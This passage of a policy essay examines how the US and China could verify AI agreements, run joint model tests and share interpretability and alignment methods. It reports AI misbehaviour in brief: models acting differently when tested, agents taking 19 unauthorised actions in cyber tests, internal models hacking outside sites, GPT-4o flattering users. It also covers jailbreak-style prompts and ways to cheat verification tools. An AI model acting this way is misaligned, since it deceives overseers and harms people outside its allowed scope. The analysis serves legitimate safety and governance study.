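In all the re-running methods, the data and the model can stay inside the trusted machine, and the rival receives only a pass or a fail. But the published systems mostly suit customers who want to check a company training a model for them. A state would be much harder to guard against, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for governments that might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

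### Proving a test result without showing the model

A developer could also declare that its model scored below some danger level on a weapons test. American, Chinese and European authorities already have initiatives that make developers report on their own systems, but the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. An American evaluator cannot get the weights of an unreleased model from a Chinese company just by asking, and a Chinese evaluator would be even less likely to get them from an American company.

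A partial answer is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes a hash of its model, then runs the agreed test and produces a proof that the model with that hash gave the reported answers. The other side can check the proof without seeing the weights. This is probably the most attractive idea in the field for two countries that trust each other very little, because it relies more on mathematics than on anyone's hardware. But producing these proofs for a large model takes a lot of computing, and IFP still lists faster cryptographic proofs of AI work as a target for prize competitions.

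A quicker method uses security features built into the chip. The chip runs the test in a protected area that even the machine's owner should be unable to read, and signs a record of what it ran. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, called Confidential Computing. The other side has to trust the chip and its maker, though, and *OVIG* cites recent research showing that AI work on such hardware can still be vulnerable to attack.

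IFP describes a third possibility, an AI inspector. Both sides would agree on an AI system that could read sensitive material at each other's sites. It would answer a narrow question, such as whether the developer had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. This could handle questions too messy for a fixed formula. But two rivals would have to trust the same AI system, which seems a lot to ask while researchers are still working out how to make AI systems trustworthy.

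A developer could pass a test with one model and release another. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, therefore includes the example claim that the model running on a cluster is the same one that passed certain tests. A checker can investigate this by taking a sample of the questions the cluster has answered, running them on the tested model and comparing the answers.

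None of these methods can correct a flawed test. Dong warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, in which case its score could be misleading even if the proof of that score is flawless.

### Security chips and separate monitoring devices

Many of these methods need equipment that keeps a record of what a cluster did that the cluster's owner cannot secretly change. This equipment can be part of the AI chips or a separate device.

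Built-in features could give the most complete view of what a chip is doing, according to Baker and colleagues. They are also the hardest to trust, because the supplier might have weakened the chip on purpose, and owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. This is a serious obstacle for the United States and China. Beijing would have to accept that an American chip reports accurately without leaking Chinese secrets, and Washington would have to trust Chinese chips in the same way.

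*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate device that sits on a data centre's network connection, copies all traffic in and out, and hashes and timestamps each piece. If the other side later asks what the cluster was doing on a certain day, the owner has to produce a declared job whose traffic matches the stored hashes. An owner who had secretly run something else could not explain the recorded traffic. The contents of the traffic can stay private because the device stores hashes of it.

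The proposal is a schematic design, and other people would have to decide which jobs an agreement should allow and check whether the declared ones comply. It also works only if all the traffic passes through the box, so someone would have to make sure that no other cable left the building. Baker and colleagues say that network devices and power sensors could be fitted to existing AI chips, though the strongest network devices would need new hardware next to the chips.

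In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules about the computations run in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. A year later, IFP found that none of the verification technologies were mature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. IFP thinks that if the two governments wanted a reliable agreement now, they would probably have to fall back on large-scale inspections or on shutting data centres down.

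Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need much less new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available. Nobody knows how well they would work between the US and China. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret cluster would take an enormous risk, and joint technical research could do little to reduce it.

It is also uncertain how much working verification tools would change governments' decisions. The blogger nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, attributes much of the belief in an inevitable AI arms race to the lack of reliable verification, but reports no clear consensus on this question. Verification would remove one reason to refuse an agreement, but a government that wants to win the race would still have others.

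### What a partner could learn or sabotage

An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips will also see how its owner protects it. Bucknall and colleagues give this as an example of how checking a harmless claim could lead to a harmful disclosure. The usual response is to have instruments do most of the inspection and to fix in advance what they may report. Harack and colleagues also suggest a mutually verified data centre, which both sides have examined and which can run private calculations for either of them. A developer could send encrypted records there for checking, which would reduce the number of foreign visitors to its own site. Some visitors would still have to install the sensors and make sure that they measure the right thing. I expect governments to accept this for commercial data centres long before military ones.

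Work on hardware could expose chip designs, because engineers need detailed knowledge of a chip to build a monitoring feature into it. Both governments treat advanced chips as strategic technology. Bucknall and colleagues reply that some proposed devices work independently of the chip they monitor. This answers most of the objection, but a checker who judges a chip's utilisation from power readings still has to know how the chip behaves under different kinds of work. The partners could measure this on chips that anyone can buy, but they might need the maker's help with a new Chinese chip.

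The most troubling possibility is that one partner plants a hidden flaw in the shared tool. That partner could then break the agreement while the tool showed it was complying, and the other country would be worse off than with no tool because it would have lowered its guard. Bucknall and colleagues suggest open code and rewards for finding flaws, which should work fairly well against ordinary mistakes and clumsy sabotage. But the rewards may be too small when a state is involved, because a secret way of cheating could be worth far more to it than any bounty.

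Publishing a design also does not prove that the factory followed it. According to Baker and colleagues, no one has yet solved the problem of scanning a finished chip to confirm that it matches its published design. As a precaution, the partners could make more devices than they need and let each side choose some at random to take apart. A saboteur would then have to limit the flaw to a few devices to have a good chance of avoiding detection.

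Each country could also keep its own means of checking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort that draws on its intelligence services. A joint technical body would give both countries everything it learned, unfiltered. A flaw in a shared device would do less damage because neither country would rely on that device alone. The drawback is less secrecy, since the more raw information each country receives, the more it learns about the other's industry.

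Baker and colleagues also warn that verification equipment could concentrate power in whoever controls it, especially if the equipment can switch chips off as well as monitor them. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Plans for a pilot

American and Chinese researchers have begun to study the subject together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how to turn broad goals into checkable claims and what would make research on verification tools trustworthy to both countries. It groups the methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues expect that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with the authorities and industry.

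IFP has the more detailed plan for building and testing the tools, but it is an American plan. The US government's testing centre, which IFP calls by its earlier name, CAISI, would lead a consortium together with industry. The consortium would first decide what it wanted to verify and by when, then set up test beds where engineers could try out devices and attempt to break them. Hardware is a major bottleneck because one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for this work might cost tens of millions. Eventually the consortium would build a complete data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

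IFP proposes a contest as an intermediate step between the test beds and the data centre. Judges would choose the most promising verification systems, and each winning team would get a small cluster that uses less than a megawatt of power. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their clusters. They could then win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. Because teams would have a reason to cheat, the contest would be much closer to the real problem than a test in which everyone complies.

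China has only a small part in the plan. IFP recommends that the two governments use their official dialogue to begin discussing which verification technologies to adopt and whether to check each other directly or bring in a third party. It also suggests that the international network of AI institutes work with similar institutes elsewhere, including China's, to make their verification techniques compatible. The same report calls for tighter chip controls to extend the American lead, which is unlikely to encourage a Chinese institute to take part.

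Some test beds already exist. Amodo is building a pilot system, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, that copies network traffic and reruns parts of the declared work. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test bed with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification tools and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo names no Chinese partner in either project. The H200 would suit one, however, because the American government has approved its sale to China.

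The Cooperative Monitoring Center at Sandia National Laboratories is a possible host for a pilot. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) proposes that American national laboratories help run unofficial dialogues that include more technical experts. It singles out the center at Sandia, where Camp and Bachman work. Their proposal covers only talks, so a pilot would need a further agreement on equipment and access.

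The United States and China could run a joint version of IFP's contest. A team from each country would run a small cluster on public data, and the teams would agree on a mock limit and try to cheat, without bringing any real secrets. The main difficulty is that a team that cheated well would show its rival a trick it might later want to use. Each side would be tempted to hold back its best methods, and a verification tool that survived the contest could still fail against those methods.

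## Shared methods for testing models

Proof that a model scored below some limit on a weapons test is worth little if the test is bad. Researchers in both countries are still learning how to test AI models, and several scholars think the two groups could learn from each other. Most of these scholars propose exchanging methods, and few suggest that Americans and Chinese run a test together.

### Exchanging methods or testing together

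The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has published two proposals. Singer (2026) wrote the more cautious one, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, in May, just before the two presidents met in Beijing. Singer wants the governments to discuss how to test models for extreme risks. They could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before release. Neither side would explain the prompts it uses to get sensitive information out of a model, or share specialist knowledge of dual-use fields such as biology. American developers would advise the officials, partly to stop them accidentally giving away trade secrets.

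These limits are easy to defend, but they exclude much of what makes a red team good. Two teams with the same staff, time and reporting rules can find very different things if one of them knows better prompts.

Singer thinks the subject is easier to discuss than it was in 2024 because Chinese researchers now test for the same dangers. Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. Because the two teams are separate, this similarity is also mildly encouraging about the tests.

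In July, Matt Sheehan published the other Carnegie proposal, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He calls the approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks from its own models for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange selected warnings and methods. The shared methods would include ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. The official dialogue could handle the sensitive subjects, and Track II meetings could handle the rest.

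Sheehan admits that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. He proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to measure safety as a percentage. A country also cannot take back a technique it has shared if it turns out to have made a rival's models 20% more capable. If technical exchanges look too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing testing in more general terms.

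An exchange could also show each side how seriously the other takes a risk. American officials cannot simply believe Beijing's statement that it is testing for a risk, but Sheehan argues that a conversation often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about it. The United States could also learn from China, whose regulators have spent several years building a system that requires companies to register and test their models, while American developers voluntarily let their government test models.

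Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, comes closer to proposing joint research. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025), an article for the state-owned newspaper China Daily, he suggests starting with shared records of incidents, such as a model producing malicious code. Researchers would compare their data on how models fail, check their testing tools against each other and identify where they need new tests. They would then hold joint red-team exercises under an academic or multilateral framework with strict protection for intellectual property. He also suggests they study how to stop people modifying a model to get round its safeguards, and how to recognise a leaked model.

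Castro says that none of this requires trust, but that seems too optimistic for the red-team exercises. If a Chinese researcher found a way around an American model's safeguards, the Americans would have to trust that researcher to report it and not pass it to someone else. The same would apply to an American researcher testing a Chinese model.

In May 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, along with joint or parallel exercises simulating AI emergencies, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. It also reports that Sun Chenghao, who works at Xiao's centre, wants the two countries to assess cross-border risks together, including terrorist misuse and loss of control over AI agents.

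Officials seem to prefer the exchange. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the new government dialogue to cover testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### How two institutes tested one model

In a joint test, the partners agree on a question, fix the test set and prompts, run the test on each side's models, and compare and publish the results. Governments have done most of this together before, but not with rivals.

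Shortly before OpenAI released its o1 model in December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) tested how well it could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development. They agreed on these subjects, but each ran its own tests and discussed its methods and findings with the other. They also showed OpenAI their initial findings before the release.

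Staff spent most of their effort fixing problems that could make the model perform below its ability. They first tried it on a small set of tasks and read the results to find such problems. The early version of o1 often made mistakes when using software tools, so staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. Then they ran the full test, fixed the remaining problems and ran it again.

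In the cyber tests, o1 looked better than older models in the American institute's test but worse in part of the British institute's. The American institute used 40 challenges from public hacking competitions and gave o1 ten attempts at each. The model solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best older model in the comparison. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which were private. Of the challenges it rated suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best older model solved 90%.

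Chance could explain some of this. On 40 challenges, a ten-point lead is a difference of four challenges. The institutes calculated the standard error, which measures how far a score might be off by luck. They subtracted one from the number of challenges, took the square root, and divided the spread of the results by it. For a score of 45% on 40 challenges, that gives about 8 percentage points. American and Chinese researchers would need to agree on such calculations before seeing any results, because a small lead for either country's model would make headlines.

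During the o1 test, experts from the US National Security Agency reviewed records of what the model did in the American cyber tests. Such a review would be hard to repeat with China. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to offer an unreleased model for it, and no American company would let a Chinese security agency read the equivalent records.

### What the network of institutes did

A network of government institutes has since run tests with many more partners. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in 2024, and the members then held two larger exercises.

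*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether models' safeguards hold up in different languages. The institutes took 699 English prompts from existing test sets, covering subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. People and machines translated the prompts into nine other languages, some of which received only part of the set, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language then did the same. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin parts to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

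Human judges found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model. The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 10.6% of Mandarin answers and 18.9% of Japanese ones. In these cases, the model had usually given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, one answer explained how to run a DNA test on a named person's hair, and the AI judge approved it because it also recommended getting legal advice.

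The differences between languages were not much larger than that error rate. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results in every language. If a US–China test relied on an AI judge alone, the judge's weakness in Mandarin could therefore look like a weakness in the models.

The other exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore-led team turned questions into instructions, so that a request to "write instructions to do x" became "do x". The team gave the agents tools that only simulated actions such as sending money, which made the test less realistic but prevented real damage. It also used two AI judges, up from one in the language exercise.

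Both reports emphasized methods over scores and did not reveal which model produced which results. Rivals could do the same. A Chinese official would find it easier to approve a test if newspapers could not report that a Chinese model had performed worse than an American one or had more dangerous abilities.

### Who took part, and what followed

No Chinese institution took part in either exercise, although both included Mandarin. The language exercise also included Cantonese. The Canadian institute translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some of the prompts no longer made sense as tests of misuse. A partner in Hong Kong could have avoided the problem. The United States is a member of the network, but neither report lists it among the participants.

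The members that took part also did not have an equal say. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented roles of all ten members. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud for the agent exercise, but there is no record of it running a model, and its tasks were scored with the leaders' tools. Canada had a similar role, so wealth does not explain the division. Public records cannot show whether either country wanted to do more.

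Neither the United States nor China would accept Kenya's position in a test of its own models. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and letting it lead at least one part of the test, including the scoring. They also think participants should be free to publish separately and keep using the test materials afterwards. These recommendations were mainly meant for African institutions, but the United States and China would probably insist on similar terms.

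The network published its findings on agents in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and Adan and colleagues list no later exercise. Since then its members have concentrated on guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guide to testing, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and get a model's best performance. They plan further guidance on agents. Chinese researchers could follow the published guide without joining the network, which would make later comparisons easier.

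### What a test can give away

Elicitation is the most awkward part of an evaluation to share. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Testers found the instruction valuable, and developers later built it into some of their products. If an American tester shared a new trick like this with a Chinese partner today, the partner could immediately use it to make Chinese models more capable.

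Testers need elicitation because scores depend heavily on it. In the American cyber test, o1 solved 35% of the challenges on an average single attempt and 45% when it had ten attempts. UK AISI reported in 2026 that agents' measured abilities also change when testers let them use more computing power. A country that put little effort into testing its models would get reassuringly low scores and might underestimate what the models can do.

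Suppose the two sides agree to exchange only their models' scores on dangerous abilities and to keep secret the techniques they use to elicit those abilities. A government that wanted to hide a dangerous model could deliberately test it with poor prompts and truthfully report the low score. The other side could confirm that the test took place, perhaps with a cryptographic proof, but not that the testers had tried hard to elicit the model's abilities.

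As a partial solution, the two sides could agree on a minimum effort for each test by fixing the number of attempts, the tools, the amount of computing and a set of published prompts. Each could privately try harder if it wished. This would rule out the least thorough tests without revealing secret techniques, but it would not show how much more the model could do for someone who knew better prompts.

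The test itself may also help a developer that wants a dangerous ability, since a numerical test would let it measure its progress, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. For example, a team trying to build a model that breaks into computers could use a well-designed set of hacking challenges arranged by difficulty.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, part of the government department ISED, warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that a good test of weapons knowledge may need detailed questions and answers about how to make weapons. It recommends that testers keep the contents of such a test private and describe how they created and checked it, possibly with a few invented examples. It would let testers share the methods they used to defeat a model's safeguards with trustworthy parties, such as members of the network. By that standard, an American tester could share these methods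 with Kenya's institute but would have no obvious basis for sharing them with a Chinese one.

Testing an agent can itself cause an incident. Dong notes that in August 2026 Britain's institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents during controlled cyber tests. If an American agent did something similar on a network shared with Chinese testers, the testers might reasonably wonder whether it was an accident. Using imitation tools and running the agents on machines with no outside connection both reduce this risk.

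### A language test and a weapons test

The difficulty of sharing test methods depends heavily on the subject. For example, the two countries might want to know both whether models give more false answers about medicines in Mandarin than in English and whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

| Step | False answers about medicines | Help with a biological weapon |
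|---|---|---|
| Write the test | Both teams write the questions and check each other's translations | Each team writes its own questions and keeps them secret |
| Run it | Both teams run the same test on open-weight models from both countries | Each team runs its own test in its own secure facility |
| Compare | Both teams compare individual answers | The teams exchange an overall result in an agreed form |
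| Publish | The method, the results and some of the questions | The method, with invented examples |

The language test is close to what the network has already done. If each model answered 700 questions per language and got about 85% right, chance would typically move each score by less than three percentage points either way. A five-point gap between the languages would therefore probably be real. Bilingual reviewers would have to check the AI judge's decisions.

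Bucknall and colleagues favour tests of this kind, but the researchers would still have to choose the topics carefully. Doctors in both countries agree on most facts about common medicines, but the researchers would disagree about the correct answers to a test of bias that included the status of Taiwan. Neither government would learn much about catastrophic risks, even from a successful test.

A test of biological-weapons knowledge would address a much more serious danger, but the questions could show a rival what a government knows about such weapons. Developers are careful about this even among themselves. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, separates information that anyone may see from what is meant for trusted experts and what should stay private. The biology chapters of the joint report on o1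 describe only American tests, even though the partner was a close ally.

If each country keeps its questions secret, the scores are hard to compare. A model that gets 30% on the American test might get 60% on an easier Chinese one. The teams could add a shared set of questions about harmless laboratory work, such as growing an ordinary bacterium, and test the same open-weight model on it. If they got similar scores, each would have some reason to think the other tests competently. If the American team got 60% and the Chinese team 45%, the Americans would learn that either their elicitation was better or the Chinese team was holding back. Even scores on harmless questions would reveal something about how advanced each side's methods are.

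Sharing general methods for the weapons test therefore makes more sense than sharing the test itself. The teams could discuss how many experts should review a question, how to measure what people can do without AI, and what result should stop a release. Singer sets roughly the same limit on sharing, which seems right for this subject.

### Evidence that both capitals would accept

Even a well-run test might not convince the other country's government. Dong gives Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. Judging whether Mythos is safe means applying standards that American institutions wrote for American products. Outsiders can rarely tell whether the developer assessed the model alone, and access to it depends more on political alliances than on safety records. Dong argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make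 export controls look respectable. The Chinese government therefore distrusts American tests, much as the US government distrusts unverified Chinese pledges.

Dong writes much more about American motives than Chinese ones. An American could object that some Chinese tests also mix safety with politics by looking for content that embarrasses the government. In practice, though, Beijing has to rely more on claims it cannot check, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight and the strongest American ones are not.

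Dong proposes that third parties run tests that others can repeat. Before a model's release, they would test it for abilities such as writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and manipulating people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model was running, which tools it used and what it did. Testing would have to continue because developers keep changing their models. Dong accepts that the two countries would still argue about where to set the limits and where the test data came from.

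Publishing a test suite is the simplest way to let others repeat a test. The network put the data from its language exercise online, so a researcher in Beijing could check the result by running the same prompts on the same two models, without asking anyone. But models can learn the answers to public tests, and according to ISED, testers can substantially reduce this risk only by holding back a large share of the questions.

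A third country could hold those questions and run the test. Singapore is a plausible host, since its institute led the language exercise and half of the agent exercise. Dong mentions researchers in Singapore and Europe as possible participants but does not propose a host. The Canadian institute thinks impartial third parties, including the network's members, are well suited to holding secret test data. Beijing might not consider the members impartial, because the United States belongs to the network and China does not. A host would have a lot of power if it both ran the models and built the scoring tools, as the leaders of the network's exercises did. Each side could limit that power by writing part of the scoring rules and rerunning a random sample of the answers.

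The questions could also stay secret. Each country would write half of them and publish a hash of its half in advance. The host would load the questions into a secure computer, run the models there and release only the scores. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that testers can keep their data private this way.

Sealing works best with open-weight models, because the host can download them and run the test on its own machine. With a closed model, the host has to either send the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them, or persuade the developer to put its weights on the host's machine. American companies would probably refuse to share their weights for a test with China. They have had trouble arranging tests even with each other. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI discussed stress-testing each other's public models and nearly reached an agreement,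 according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

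## Interpretability and alignment methods

A test can show that a model misbehaves. Interpretability research may explain why, and *alignment* methods, which train a model to do what its developers intend, may correct the behavior. Sharing these methods is especially controversial because a model is also more useful when its owner understands and can direct it. Neither interpretability nor alignment is among the four areas that Bucknall and colleagues rated.

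### RAND's warning

RAND's January 2025 commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* makes the most direct case for restraint. It supports talking with China about AI safety, but argues that Americans should probably avoid technical cooperation because many safety methods also make AI more capable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the answers people prefer, whatever their preferences are. A developer can use it to reward support for freedom and equality or for Chinese Communist Party ideology.

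China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes sample questions, sold as a supplement to a Chinese standard, that test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a potential threat to state power. An American who helped a Chinese company align its models more reliably might also help it censor them more reliably. It is too late to withhold RLHF. Concordia AI reported in May 2024 that Chinese alignment research had moved beyond improving it, so RAND's point now applies to newer methods.

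RAND also warns that a developer could use a test of hacking skills to train those skills into a model. Interpretability research poses a less direct risk, because its findings have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are especially valuable to developers who are short of advanced chips, as many in China are.

A safety method could worry the US government even if it didn't make a model more capable. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. If China trusted its AI more, it might use it in more military systems, where AI that was only slightly safer could still start a crisis.

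RAND would rather have the two countries discuss how to manage AI risks, which "red lines" should cause alarm, and how to run a safety institute. It also suggests discussing incident reporting, which Americans could learn about from China because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. These discussions would build relationships that closer cooperation might need later, but each country would still have to work out for itself how to make its models safe.

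### How understanding a model can improve it

RLHF training that discourages harmful answers also makes a model a better assistant, because people prefer answers that are correct, relevant and clear. Interpretability research can improve models less directly, since researchers first have to find something inside a model and then use it in a new design.

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called *attention* to draw on earlier words in a text. Interpretability researchers found that some parts of this mechanism, called *induction heads*, find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy the word that followed it. If a news story has already mentioned a Senator Okafor, an induction head helps the model produce "Okafor" the next time "Senator" appears.

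*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) documents a spillover from this discovery. The researchers studied how models pick up an unfamiliar artificial language from examples and found that Transformers used a more elaborate induction head, which matches several words in a row. They then built simple heads of this kind into several types of language model and tested the models on ordinary text. The Transformer improved most. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, fell by 6.7%.

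That is a useful gain from a minor change, but it is small compared with IFP's estimate of the yearly improvement in training efficiency, and is probably not enough to affect which country leads.

Other researchers have looked for ways to reduce computing through interpretability. *Zoology* (2023) uses the term "mechanistic design" for turning explanations of models into new designs. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) presents an alternative to attention, tested on small tasks inspired partly by interpretability research. Standard attention compares each word with the words before it, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. The computation Hyena needs grows more slowly with text length. RAND worries that this kind of saving could help developers with few chips.

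The total spillover depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists several more cases, including better image-recognition models, and argues that all major innovations in AI came from close study of how networks learn and behave. Counting all such study as interpretability makes the spillover enormous, but it also includes a great deal of ordinary AI research that both countries will do anyway. The known gains from specialised interpretability work alone are much smaller.

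Potts, who works at Stanford, is less positive about the safety benefits, and thought as of August 2025 that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, for example, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. A joint project would therefore carry a small risk of spillover for a safety benefit that researchers still have to demonstrate. Potts would fund the research anyway, expecting behavioural tests to start failing as people use AI in higher-stakes settings.

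### What joint work would add to published papers

Each country can already read much of the other's research. Concordia AI's database holds more than 700 technical safety papers that Chinese authors released between April 2023 and November 2025, according to its newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). *Nathan Goes to China*, from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, reports that Chinese researchers were releasing 50 to 60 such papers a month by mid-2026. It also mentions a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read American discussions of AI safety every day and report on them.

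In 2024, Concordia AI found less work in China on interpreting frontier models than on other safety topics. Alibaba's Qwen team has since released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of interpretability tools for seven of its models. The tools are *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a model's internal state as a combination of features that people can, ideally, recognise. One of the models represents its state at each layer with 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder describes that state with only 50 or 100 of its roughly 64,000 features, so a researcher has far less to examine.

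In one case, a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team found a strongly active feature for Chinese, weakened it, and got an answer entirely in English. The team also used such features during training to reduce language mixing and repetition. The tools can therefore help outside safety researchers and improve Alibaba's products.

This openness weakens the case for refusing to cooperate. RAND considers a similar objection, that skilled Chinese researchers will eventually make most of the same discoveries independently, and replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. But no lead remains once a finding is public, so RAND's reply is a better argument for delaying publication than for refusing to cooperate. Researchers have debated such delays. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an online discussion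 from 2023, argues for deciding case by case. One participant suggested invitation-only workshops as a less harmful way to encourage good work.

Joint work would help each side by revealing details that papers tend to leave out, such as failed experiments and practical knowledge of how to get a method to work. But a cautious government would least want to share these details.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) is a recent example of researchers at American and Chinese institutions studying models' internals together. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team worked with researchers at Tsinghua, Stanford, MIT and Edinburgh to improve model performance. In a standard Transformer, attention must divide a fixed total among the available words, even if none of them is relevant, and much of it goes to the first word. The team added a gate, a multiplier that can shrink the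 result of the attention step towards zero, and the first word's average share fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

The gate also made the models better. In one with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, about 4%, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by two points. A project like this would be hard to classify as either safety or capability research, since the same change removed an odd behavior and improved performance. The Americans also gained from the work, because the team compared more than 30 variants, which takes far more computing than most university groups have, and published the results publicly.

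No US–China interpretability project focused mainly on safety seems to have matched this one. In such a project, one team could train a small model to have a hidden habit, such as giving worse advice to certain users, and the other could search the model's internals for it. A team working alone would find it harder to run a convincing test because it would know what it had hidden.

### Publishing alignment research or leading in it

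Before the official talks of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a much more open policy than RAND's. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz want the two governments to declare jointly that research on alignment and control (keeping a model within human limits) is a public good, and to commit to publishing the latest results. They argue that better alignment gives nobody a lasting competitive advantage, and that a country which keeps a good technique to itself makes it more likely that another will build a model nobody can control.

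In The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), the researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue that the United States might benefit from publishing some safety methods even if China did not reciprocate. Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models, which Americans also use. Loke and Casper report that Chinese companies made 41% of the models that people download from Hugging Face. A safer Chinese model would therefore protect many people outside China, at least until someone removed its safeguards.

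The proposal covers only alignment and control, and it calls for American companies to keep guarding their other technology. It involves no joint laboratory or shared models, so the two countries could publish their results without working together. They would still have to decide what counts as alignment. RLHF would surely qualify, but it made models much more useful, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that alignment gives no lasting advantage. The governments would also need the companies to cooperate, and the American government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

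RAND and the Center for American Progress make different assumptions about what Chinese developers would do without American help. Better alignment could remove a useful restraint if doubts about reliability are keeping them from using AI in dangerous settings, but it would make accidents less likely if they would go ahead anyway. American companies' behaviour suggests that such doubts do not hold developers back for long. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after disclosing in July 2026 that their internal models had hacked outside sites, but largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards. Armies may be more cautious, so RAND's argument is probably stronger for military systems.

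Interpretability research could also give one country an advantage over the other. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, argues that officials and commanders will not rely on AI they do not understand, so better interpretability would let the United States use AI with more confidence in high-stakes areas, including military and intelligence work. RAND is concerned that better interpretability would also make China more confident in using AI for such work.

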